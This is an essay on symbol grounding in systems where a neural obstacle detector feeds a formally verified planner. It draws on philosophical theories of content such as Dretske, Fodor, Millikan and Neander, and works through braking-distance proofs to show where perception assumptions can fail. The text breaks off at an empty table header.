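# Symbol grounding between learned perception and formally verified planners

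## A neural detector that feeds a verified planner

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, made by something other than more symbols. The topic comes from the study of the mind and has a practical form in robots and automated vehicles. Many of these machines split their software into two parts. The first, the perception module, is a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images or other sensor data into a few symbols such as "obstacle_ahead". The second, the planner, uses these symbols to compute what the machine should do. It is a verified planner if its designers have formally proved that its actions are safe, given stated premises about its inputs. Because the proof is about symbols rather than physical obstacles, the machine's safety depends heavily on the network that connects the two.

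*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes an example of this division, though without a safety proof of this kind. A network converts images into symbols with confidence scores, and a classical planner uses them to build action sequences, such as picking up one object and placing it on another. Proofs about such a system as a whole are harder to obtain. According to *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other physical AI systems, verification methods do not yet combine neural perception, symbolic reasoning and guarantees about overall behaviour well in open environments.

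### The system in five parts

The usual model is a loop with five parts: the state of the world, a sensor, the perception module, the planner and the dynamics. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) defines it as follows. At time t the world is in a state s_t, which for a car includes its speed and whatever lies in its lane. The sensor produces a reading r_t, such as an image. One state can produce many different images, with probabilities that depend on conditions such as the light. The perception module p computes an estimate y_t = p(r_t), the planner g computes a command u_t = g(y_t), and the dynamics f determine the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).

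The planner's only input is y_t. It has no access to s_t, and if it had, nobody would need the network. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, bring this out by folding sensor and network into one function h, which depends on the state x and the environment e:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e)))

Alongside h, they define a perfect observer h*, which reads the relevant quantity directly from the true state. They assume that some controller keeps the system safe when h* supplies its input. That guarantee no longer holds when the learned h replaces h*. In one of their simulated scenes of cruise control in bad weather, the network failed to detect a vehicle on the road. Accuracy on the same task can also vary greatly with the environment. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet, a Boeing network for steering aircraft along taxiways, estimated heading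 correctly on 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

### What a safety proof establishes

A formal proof of safety covers every possible run of a mathematical model of a machine, even if there are infinitely many, while a test covers only one run of the machine itself. A computer program checks the steps of the proof. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, produced such proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their theorems have the form F → [α]G, which means that if condition F holds at the start, then G holds after every run of the program α. The program α consists of the robot's control loop and the physics of its motion, and G is the condition that the distance to every obstacle is greater than zero.

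Their simplest theorem is that the robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. Among its premises are a minimum braking power b, a maximum acceleration A, a maximum reaction delay ε, obstacles that stay where they are, and a safe starting state. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the current speed. The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake to a halt. The second is the ground it may cover before its next decision, if it accelerates as hard as it can in the meantime, plus the extra braking that this acceleration makes necessary. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no pass through the loop can make false: the distance to the obstacle is always greater than v²/(2b).

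Take a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², and has a total delay of 0.5 s between the moment an obstacle comes into range and the moment the brakes act. Suppose it holds its speed during the delay, so that A = 0. The formula becomes εv + v²/(2b), or

0.5 × 15 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m

At exactly 30 m the car would come to rest touching the obstacle, so Mitsch and colleagues require strictly more. A real design would add a margin to the 30 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives similar theorems for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for the distances that automated cars should keep. The safe distance there also allows for worst-case behaviour throughout the reaction time and for the evasive response that follows.

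A designer can now state the theorem that this car never hits a stationary obstacle, provided that "obstacle_ahead" is true whenever an obstacle is in the lane within 30 m. (The other premises, about brakes, delay and starting with the obstacle out of range, are unchanged.) The proviso about "obstacle_ahead" is the perception assumption, the premise of the planner's proof that links a symbol to a condition in the world. That condition, an obstacle in the lane within 30 m, is the symbol's intended meaning. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats a proved distance of this sort as the minimum range that a robot's obstacle sensors must cover.

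If the symbol first turns true at 20 m, the car travels 7.5 m before the brakes act and has 12.5 m left. It then hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 12.5) = √100 = 10 m/s. If the symbol turns true at 10 m, the car hits at about 14 m/s, and at anything under 7.5 m it hits at full speed, before the brakes act. The theorem remains valid in all of these cases because it is a conditional and its premise was false.

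Better modelling can address part of this problem. Mitsch and colleagues prove further versions of their theorems for sensors with bounded errors, which require a longer safe distance. If the car's measured speed may be off by 1 m/s and the obstacle is stationary, their formula for uncertain speed gives 8 + 25.6 = 33.6 m. If the car's measured position may be off by 2 m, the distance grows by 2 m. These versions no longer assume exact measurement, but they do assume that the error stays within a bound, and somebody still has to show that it does. If the network misses an obstacle altogether, there is no measured distance to add a margin to. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". A model is sound if it leaves out no behaviour of the real system, and proofs inside the model do not establish that.

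Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, show exactly where the missing piece sits. They split the loop into M₁, the controller and the dynamics, and M₂, the sensor and the perception network. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. (This A is an assumption, no longer an acceleration.) One rule then yields safety for the whole:

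- ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the controller and dynamics have property P under assumption A.
- ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: the sensor and network satisfy A, with no further assumption.
- Therefore ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩: the two halves running together have property P.

For the car, P is the absence of collisions and A is the perception assumption. The verified planner supplies the first line. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of the second line infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the random conditions around it with mathematical precision. Engineers also typically train such networks from labelled data without writing any formal requirement to check them against.

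### Harnad's problem

The worry that a formal system could run perfectly well without its symbols being about anything is older than these machines, and *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave it its name. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, was writing about the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and he began with a strict definition of a symbol system in eight conditions. Such a system has arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens. They operate purely on the shape of the tokens, by combining and recombining them. Some tokens are atomic and others are composite strings. Lastly, the whole system must be open to a systematic interpretation, so that its strings can be read as standing for objects or describing states of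 affairs. A thermostat does not meet this definition, because although an observer may describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", nothing inside it contains that rule.

A verified planner and its proof both fit the definition closely. If "obstacle_ahead" were renamed "x17" throughout both, the program would run the same way and the proof would still hold, because the English name is only there to help the engineers.

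Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains meaningless marks with more meaningless marks, so the person never learns what any of them mean. The standard reply, which he attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor among others, is that symbols get their meaning when the system has the right connection to the world. Harnad thought the whole difficulty was in explaining what the right connection is. Many supporters of the symbolic theory treated the symbol system as a self-contained module that "need only be hooked up to peripheral devices" to see the things its symbols refer to. In his view that trivialised the problem, because the hard part is picking out those objects and states of affairs from sensory input.

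Harnad's own proposal was a hybrid with three kinds of representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of the pattern that an object casts on the sensory surface. They let a creature judge whether two inputs are alike and how much they differ, but they are no use for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. To identify objects, the system has to reduce them to categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from non-members. Harnad suggested finding these features with a neural network that learns from examples with feedback about their names. The category names are the elementary symbols, and symbolic representations are strings of them. Someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse & stripes", because the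 new symbol inherits the grounding of the old ones.

Critics had long doubted that such features exist, since all views of all horses may have nothing in common. "Stationary obstacle" looks like a worse case than "horse", because an overturned lorry and a mattress look so different. Harnad replied that people do sort things successfully by sight, so the features must exist, and that nobody had yet looked for them properly. He added that the features need only distinguish a category from the alternatives it could be confused with, and that the network learns them from the sample of alternatives it has met. This gives a detector less to learn, but if every obstacle in its training images is a vehicle, it can tell obstacles from everything else in those images by features of vehicles, which may not help it detect a mattress.

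### A meaning that the designers supply

Harnad would have objected to the car's design, although its detector and planner look much like his hybrid, in which a network learns categories from sensory input and a symbolic part reasons over their names. In his scheme, the symbolic level is not autonomous, and the features that ground the symbols constrain how the system may manipulate them. A verified planner is deliberately autonomous. Păsăreanu and colleagues can analyse the controller only because they set the network aside. They first test the controller under perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state, to find errors unrelated to the network. In effect, the engineers then connect a finished symbolic module to a peripheral device.

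They can defend this because they want something different from what Harnad wanted. He wanted intrinsic meaning, which a symbol has for the system that uses it, as thoughts have meaning for the thinker. Derived meaning comes from an outside interpreter. A camera's image and a pocket calculator's numerals have only derived meaning. Harnad (2003), in a later article also titled *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, says the meaning of the numerals is in our heads, but this doesn't make the calculator less useful. In 1990 he granted that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind and that artificial intelligence in general doesn't need intrinsic meaning, though he expected that robotics and machine vision might gain from it. In the car, the designers supply the interpretation when they write down the perception assumption, and that derived meaning may well be enough for the proof.

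However, people type the calculator's inputs and read its outputs, so they can connect its numerals with quantities. No person makes that connection between the road and "obstacle_ahead". The designers can define the symbol, but the network may produce it in circumstances that don't fit the definition. The question then becomes whether the network's behaviour matches the designers' definition, which is more tractable than whether the symbol means anything to the car. Harnad's criteria for a grounded system apply rather well here. The planner meets the formal criterion. The behavioural criterion requires the system to tell apart, recognise and describe *everything* that its symbols stand for, and a test set contains only some of those things.

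Any system of this design raises two questions. The first is what fixes the meaning of the symbol. It could mean what the designers say it means, but they did not program the network's responses, and training may have made the network respond to some other condition that coincided with obstacles in the data. The symbol also cannot simply mean whatever makes the detector fire, because then it could never be wrong. This difficulty is known as the disjunction problem.

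The other question is whether a guarantee about the symbol covers only the network's output or also what is actually on the road. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the first kind in *Check Your Blind Spots*. Their method saves computing power by running a lightweight detector on a low-resolution image. It then inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's input to find where an unseen object would change the car's action, and runs a better detector mainly in those places, on a sharper version of the image. They prove that, for certain braking controllers and some other planners, the resulting action is the same as if the better detector had processed the whole image. Real images meet the proof's conditions only approximately, and on three driving datasets the two actions agreed on 97.5 to 98.7% of frames. The proof treats the better detector's output as correct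 even when it is wrong. If that detector misses a stalled lorry 25 m ahead, the theorem guarantees the action the planner would choose if the lorry were not there.

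## Meaning from what makes the detector fire

One answer to the question of what fixes a symbol's meaning is that it means whatever its occurrence indicates, in the way that tracks in the snow indicate an animal. Philosophers call theories of this kind informational semantics. The best known comes from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his own summary of it, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

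P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is a thing in the world, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The connection must also be lawful, so a thermometer carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm.

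### Why certainty, and why no detector reaches it

Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1 also apply to the car. If 0.9 were enough, "obstacle_ahead" could carry the information that something is in the lane (at 0.91) and that it is within 30 m (also at 0.91), but not that it is in the lane within 30 m, because the probability of both together can be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If the symbol makes a certain image pattern 0.91 probable, and the pattern makes an obstacle 0.91 probable, the symbol may make an obstacle only 0.83 probable. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would weaken the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

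Hardly anything meets this standard. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, doubt that any state in nature makes another, distinct state certain. Dretske dealt with this by excluding some possibilities. People reading a voltmeter, for example, assume that its spring is sound and that nobody has tampered with it. He called such assumptions channel conditions, assigned their failure a probability of zero, and admitted that the choice of them is partly pragmatic. A clean lens might be a channel condition for the car's camera. Steam plumes and posters of lorries are harder to exclude, because cars do meet them. Dretske held that nobody can see that Jimmy has come home if it might be his twin Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes at that hour. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes called the requirement of certainty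 a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan.

Even a detector that met the standard might not satisfy the planner's proof. Dretske's condition is that if the symbol is true, there is certainly an obstacle. The proof's perception assumption is that if there is an obstacle in the lane within 30 m, the symbol is true. A detector that always set "obstacle_ahead" to true would satisfy the proof, but the car would never move. In Dretske's terms, the proof requires the symbol to carry information when it is *false*, by making it certain that the next 30 m of lane are clear.

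### Comparing probabilities instead

Later informational theories, several of which Artiga and Sebastián describe, compare probabilities instead of requiring certainty. For Chris Eliasmith, a neural state represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. He considers both the probability of the state given the cause, which an experimenter can measure by presenting the cause, and the probability of the cause given the state, which matters to an animal that has access only to its own states. Marius Usher requires that the cause make the state more probable than any other cause does, and that the state make the cause more probable than any other state does. Robert Rupert keeps only the first requirement and restricts it to natural kinds, which probably do not include obstacles.

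An invented detector with invented numbers shows how these proposals work. Over 1,000 scenes it behaves as follows.

| Scene | Number | Symbol true |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane within 30 m | 95 | 95 |
| Mattress or other debris in the lane within 30 m | 5 | 0 |
| Steam plume | 80 | 24 |
| Poster of a vehicle | 20 | 10 |
| Nothing | 800 | 0 |

The symbol is true in 129 scenes, and 95 of these (74%) contain an obstacle. Of the 100 obstacles, 95 make the symbol true.

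### Plumes, posters and the disjunction problem

According to Jerry Fodor's 1984 version of the disjunction problem, a theory of meaning based on correlation cannot count the 34 false alarms as errors. If a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, then "obstacle, plume or poster" is a better candidate than "obstacle", because it fits 100% of the symbol's occurrences, including the false alarms, rather than 74%. *Disjunction and Distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) quotes Fodor's argument at length.

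The philosopher Robert Cummins points out in the chapter *Covariance II* that a more detailed description can always turn an unreliable cause into a reliable one. So it doesn't help to reply that plumes are unreliable causes because only 24 of 80 made the symbol true. Perhaps all 24 were dense white plumes in low sun, and such plumes always set off the detector.

The problem can also arise when nobody is deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The question caused the thought, but the thought is not false and does not mean "dog or question". Similarly, a car's start-up self-test might briefly set "obstacle_ahead" to true, but no engineer would want to add "or self-test" to that symbol's meaning.

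Usher's comparison between causes does better than simple correlation. Obstacles make the symbol true 95% of the time, plumes 30%, posters 50% and all three together 64.5%, so the comparison favors "obstacle" over "obstacle, plume or poster". But this result depends on how reliably look-alikes trigger the detector. Artiga and Sebastián discuss the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. If droneflies triggered the predator's "bee" state more reliably than bees do, the state would mean "dronefly" on this theory, which would not explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Similarly, a sharp, well-lit poster could trigger a detector 98% of the time, more often than obstacles do.

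They also object that meaning should not depend on how common things are, since killing some bees should not change what a predator's state is about. This objection applies most directly to the probability of the cause given the symbol. If there were ten times as many plumes, obstacles would cause 28% of the symbol's occurrences instead of 74%, but they would still set off the detector 95% of the time.

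### Obstacles that leave the symbol false

A false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and may endanger the traffic behind. The theorem about stationary obstacles still holds, because the controller is always allowed to brake. But the five missed mattresses and pieces of debris make the theorem's premise false.

Philosophers met a similar difficulty. What Fodor called the crude causal theory says that a symbol expresses a property if *all and only* instances of the property cause the symbol. False alarms violate "only" and misses violate "all". Plenty of cats never cause anyone to think "cat", but Cummins explains that Fodor needed the "all" because without it the symbol might refer only to the cats that do cause it, such as black-and-white cats or one particular grey cat. In the same way, "obstacle_ahead" might mean "vehicle ahead", in which case failing to fire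 for a mattress would not be a miss.

The comparison between causes favours this narrow reading, since vehicles make the symbol true 100% of the time and obstacles only 95%. The comparison therefore solves the false-alarm problem but makes the problem of misses worse. False alarms can be defined away by widening a symbol's meaning, and misses by narrowing it. If the symbol means exactly what makes it true, the detector is perfect by definition. The designers could then prove that the car never hits anything that sets off its detector in time, but the proof would not cover objects the detector misses, such as the mattress.

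The claim that all obstacles would set off the detector if they had a fair chance is empty if a fair chance means conditions in which the detector works. Fodor thought it enough that some mechanism links the things to the symbol, and that one can identify the mechanism without using words like "meaning". Cummins replies that identifying it is easy and explains nothing, because one can pick an occasion on which a cat did cause "cat" and point to whatever happened then. An engineer needs the conditions in measurable terms, such as light level and distance, to check whether they hold on a given road. Fodor considered the disjunction problem less serious than this one, and he was right in the case of a car, which must avoid hitting things.

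### Replies to the disjunction problem

Dretske replied that a state gets its meaning during the period when the learner acquires it. A child learns "bird" from examples, with corrections, until a state in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, that is a mistake, because that state developed to encode information about birds.

This fits a neural network better than a child. Cummins objects that nobody can say without circularity when learning ends, but engineers can name the day they fixed the network's parameters and may still have the training images. Suppose the training set contained 500 obstacles, all vehicles, and no plumes or posters. Suppose also that the network classified every image correctly. Then P(obstacle | symbol) was 1 in training and is 0.74 on the road, and the 34 later false alarms are errors.

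Two difficulties remain. First, a plume in the training set would also have set off the detector, so the detector was already disposed to respond to plumes during training, even though none appeared. Second, the training data fit "vehicle" and "obstacle" equally well. Dretske considered a similar case, in which a child learns "water" from samples that all contain oxygen atoms. To find out which property causes the response, he would test the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The equivalent test for the car is a mattress, and the detector's failure to respond suggests that it learned "vehicle". With that meaning, the reply can count responses to plumes as errors, but it can no longer count the failure to detect a mattress as one.

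**Asymmetric dependence.** In 1987 Fodor proposed looking at how a symbol's causal connections depend on one another. Shrews make people think "mouse" only because mice do and shrews look like mice. If mice stopped having this effect, shrews would too, but someone who learned to recognise shrews would still think "mouse" on seeing a mouse. The symbol therefore means "mouse", because its other causes depend on mice. Likewise, plumes set off the detector because they look like obstacles.

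Engineers can test part of this by retraining a network with plumes labelled as clear road and checking whether it still responds to vehicles. But if a dense plume and a white van in fog look the same to the camera, a network that learns to ignore plumes will also ignore some vans. Cummins makes this objection about people who cannot tell shrews from mice. Whatever breaks one connection breaks the other, so the asymmetry disappears. Even in the favourable case, Fodor has to imagine two different changes. He must cut the link between a mousy look and the symbol to stop both mice and shrews from triggering it, but cut the link between shrews and the mousy look to stop shrews alone. In Cummins's view, a definition that has to be applied this carefully no longer explains why the symbol means "mouse".

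Cummins also describes a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and one girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. A network trained only on foam dummies of vehicles would be in a similar position. It responds to real vehicles because it responds to dummies, but its makers trained it on dummies so that it would respond to real vehicles, so neither connection is clearly more basic. Fodor answered that only present dispositions count, which Cummins found ad hoc. In any case, Fodor's theory doesn't address mattresses, because it ranks the causes of a symbol and mattresses are not among them.

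**Positive correlation.** Sober, Shapiro and Roche make a more modest proposal in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*. If a belief has the content p precisely when the belief and p are positively correlated, then misrepresentation is possible, because the correlation need not be perfect. The detector's symbol is positively correlated with obstacles, which are in 10% of all scenes and 74% of those where the symbol is true. But it is also positively correlated with plumes (8% and 19%), posters (2% and 8%) and the disjunction of all three (20% and 100%). Whenever each of several mutually exclusive causes makes a symbol more probable, so does their disjunction. Positive correlation therefore allows for error but does not determine which occurrences are errors. Sober and his colleagues add that natural selection can sometimes favour a belief with the content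 X over one with the content "X or Y", an explanation that also involves how an organism uses the belief.

### The object, the light or the pixels

Between the lorry and the symbol lie the light that reaches the lens and the array of pixels that the network processes. The symbol correlates with all of these, and a theory of meaning has to say which of them it is about. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. Let B be the symbol's being true, X an obstacle in the lane, and C an obstacle-like pattern of pixels. If the obstacle affects the symbol only through the pixels, then

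P(B | X) = P(B | C) · P(C | X) + P(B | not-C) · P(not-C | X)

This is a weighted average of P(B | C) and the smaller P(B | not-C), so it is lower than P(B | C) unless every obstacle produces the pattern. In an ordinary network the pixels determine the output, so P(B | C) can be 1 if C covers exactly the images that make the symbol true. A comparison between causes will then always rank the pixels above the lorry.

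Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, and 240 combinations of them, and proved that none can solve both the distality problem and the disjunction problem. Only one basic theory can favour the object over the image. It takes the symbol's meaning to be the most probable cause given the symbol, but it always ranks a disjunction above its parts. They also found an odd-looking formula with squared probabilities that passes both tests, but it fails when each of the rival causes raises the probability of the symbol, as plumes and vehicles do here.

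In 1986 Dretske proposed another solution, which Cummins also discusses. Certain marine bacteria steer by internal magnets that lead them away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Their magnets might indicate safe water or merely the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske imagined a creature that steers by both a magnet and a temperature sensor. Its steering state correlates only with the safe water that both signals indicate, not with either signal alone. A car that combines a camera with radar resembles this creature, because no single light pattern or echo accompanies every occurrence of its symbol. The symbol could still mean "this light pattern or that echo". Dretske answered that a creature that keeps learning new cues has no fixed list of them. Cummins accepts this as progress on the problem of depth but thinks it doesn't help with the problem of mice and shrews.

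A related proposal by Peter Schulte requires a constancy mechanism, whose output for an object stays stable as the light, angle or distance changes. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that a core part of Schulte's proposal is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's solution, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction.

The choice of depth matters because the car must avoid physical objects such as lorries, and a proof about pixels doesn't establish whether one is there. For instance, a proof that a network's output stays the same under small changes to an image doesn't show that the output correctly describes what was in front of the camera.

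### When is an odd response an error?

This question of depth has practical importance because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another, decals on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign. Researchers at first attributed such errors to noise that the network had memorised from its training set.

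Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of a network's responses to adversarial images may have a reasonable basis. He relies on experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks still classified new, natural images well. When they instead removed features that people cannot perceive from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The networks had apparently learned to use imperceptible patterns that help predict what a picture shows.

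Buckner warns that such patterns may not be real properties of the objects. They may be artifacts, which are predictive but come partly from the processing method. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light, but the flare is not in the scene. Similarly, sunlight flickering through the trees on one of his cycling routes regularly gave him a migraine aura, which predicted that forest perfectly but was not part of it. He says that whether something counts as an artifact depends on what the investigator wants to know.

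The car's detector might respond to a fine texture that accompanies vehicles in photographs, and so fire at a roadside banner printed with that texture. This is an error only if the detector is supposed to detect obstacles, since it has detected the texture correctly. Facchin makes a similar point in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, where he argues that the misclassification of adversarial examples cannot be satisfactorily explained without contents about the world. He is arguing against Frances Egan's view that the only contents really present in a computing system are mathematical, such as numbers or vectors. His argument seems right, because a network that outputs "gibbon" for the altered panda has computed its function correctly.

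Buckner notes that many adversarial images are artificial, and there is no fact about what they really show. Road scenes are easier to judge because there either is something in the lane or there isn't. Engineers can also use the tests he suggests for artifacts, checking whether differently built networks find the same pattern and whether changing the pattern changes anything that matters. If they remove the texture from a real lorry and the symbol turns false, they have found a miss that accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed.

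### What an engineer can get from correlation

Once the designers have stated the intended meaning, correlation data can show how often the detector departs from it, in which direction and in what conditions. But the data cannot select that meaning, because the same table fits an obstacle detector with 34 false alarms and 5 misses, a vehicle detector with no misses, or a perfect detector of vehicles, certain plumes and certain posters. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that information must be combined with another notion, such as function, which concerns what a state is supposed to indicate.

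A measured correlation also cannot establish the "whenever" in the perception assumption. Suppose a detector finds all of 1,000 test obstacles, drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive. Its true miss rate could still be 0.3%, because a detector with that miss rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the test set contains no mattresses, the result doesn't show whether the detector can find them.

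## Meaning from what the detector is for

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that ancestral hearts helped their owners survive by pumping, while the noise made no difference. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that theories that base meaning on function usually define a thing's function in this way, as the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured things of its type. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. This definition allows for malfunction. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because secreting it is how ancestral glands benefited their owners.

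Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on the function of the system that produces or uses it. Since a system can fail to perform its function, its states can be false. This offers a solution to the disjunction problem, because plumes can regularly set off a detector without becoming part of what its symbol means, if detecting plumes is not the detector's function. Dretske moved to a theory of this kind in 1986, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

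Artefacts have functions too. A trackpad's function is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it to. A theory of the mind based on such functions would be circular, since intentions already have content. Engineers can still use them, because derived meaning is enough for the planner's proof. Larry Wright proposed one formula for both organisms and artefacts: the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This formula is too loose. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, the formula makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way. For a trained network, this raises the question of who or what decides which effects are beneficial.

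### Flies and dark specks

The standard example in this literature is a frog that shoots out its tongue at any small, dark thing moving across its field of view. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a passing airgun pellet. Some state in the frog's brain links seeing the object to snapping at it, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

Ruth Millikan starts from the state's consumer, the system that uses it. Here that is the frog's prey-catching system. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the state helped such systems to persist. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means that frog food is there, and it is false if the object is a pellet. In another example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped only when there was danger.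 Millikan concludes that whatever produces a signal has to match it to the way the consumer uses it.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate why use matters with an example in *Use and usability*. Someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information as before, so correlation alone gives no basis for saying that they misrepresent anything. Likewise, if someone wired the car's detector backwards, so that "obstacle_ahead" was true on clear roads and false before obstacles, the symbol would carry the same information as before. It would be wrong because the planner brakes when the symbol is true.

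Karen Neander starts from the producer, the frog's visual system. In her view, this system has the function of responding to something, which means that the thing causes it to enter a certain state. Frogs' eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual mistake, since its visual system is working as it should. A frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand because its visual system misrepresents the hand.

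Fodor objected that functions cannot settle such disputes. If flies and dark specks always occurred together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one would have been as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, yet only the pumping explains why there are hearts. But this reply does not show whether Millikan or Neander is right, because the frog detects specks to catch flies and catches flies to eat, and each step helped to cause the selection.

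Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, arranges the options on a scale from low contents, such as "dark speck", to high ones, such as "food". He reports Manolo Martínez's point that a state with low content is more likely to be true when it occurs, but a true state with high content is more valuable to the animal. The detector from the earlier table shows the same trade-off. If "obstacle_ahead" means only that something looks like a vehicle, it may be right every time it occurs. If it means there is an obstacle, it is right less often, but when it is right, braking prevents a collision.

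Critics say that Millikan's theory leads to absurdly detailed contents such as "uninfected food with no crow about", because an infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby. Neander's theory risks implying that the frog's state represents the light on its retina. She replies that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round, but Bergman notes that many critics think this reply fails. He concludes that the frog's state has no single precise content, much as a vague word has no sharp boundary. He argues that this best explains why theorists cannot even agree on which answer a correct theory should give.

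### The same dispute about the car

On Neander's account, training gave the network a disposition to respond to certain visible features of vehicles, and the symbol means that those features are present. The symbol is therefore correct when it turns true for a poster of a lorry, which has those features, and when it stays false for a mattress, which lacks them. Nearly all the errors in the table no longer count as errors, except breakdowns such as a memory fault that makes the symbol true on an empty road. This may accurately describe what the network learned, but it makes the symbol useless as a premise about collisions.

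On Millikan's account, the planner is the symbol's consumer. Braking for an obstacle serves its purpose only if there is something in the lane to hit, and driving on serves its purpose only if the next 30 m are clear. These conditions give each of the symbol's two values a content, so "true" is an error in the case of the poster and "false" is an error in the case of the mattress.

The complaint about excessive detail is easier to answer for the car than for the frog. Braking also fails if the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s², but nobody wants "obstacle_ahead" to mean "obstacle ahead and brakes in order". Millikan can exclude background conditions that stay the same whatever the state is, such as gravity in the frog's case. The designers of a verified planner have already written down which conditions are background. The premises about brakes and delay apply whether the symbol is true or false,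 and only the perception assumption links the symbol's value to the road.

Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan is harder to dismiss. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them detect red and enjoy it. The mutants climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means that no snorf are nearby, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result because she separates what a state represents from what causes it.

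A detector would be like the kimu if it responded only to lit tail lights because the stopped vehicles in its training images had them on. Neander's theory better describes the detector's behaviour and predicts that the car will not brake for an unlit lorry. Millikan's theory explains why that is an error. An engineer needs both theories and has no reason to treat either one's answer as the symbol's only content.

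### Five possible sources of the function

So far the detector's function has come from how the planner uses it, but there are other candidates. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest three possible sources for the purpose of an AI system's states: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the machine taken together. They leave the choice among these open. Their question is what makes a state attribute a property to something, such as high credit risk to a loan applicant.

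"obstacle_ahead" has at least five candidate meanings, and a transparent barrier can count as an obstacle under some of them but not others. Suppose some of the training images show a lane closed by a transparent plastic barrier. The annotators who marked the obstacles in each image never marked these barriers, so the images entered the training set labeled "clear". When the finished car approaches such a barrier, the symbol stays false.

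| Source of the function | What the symbol should report | Is staying false an error? |
|---|---|---|
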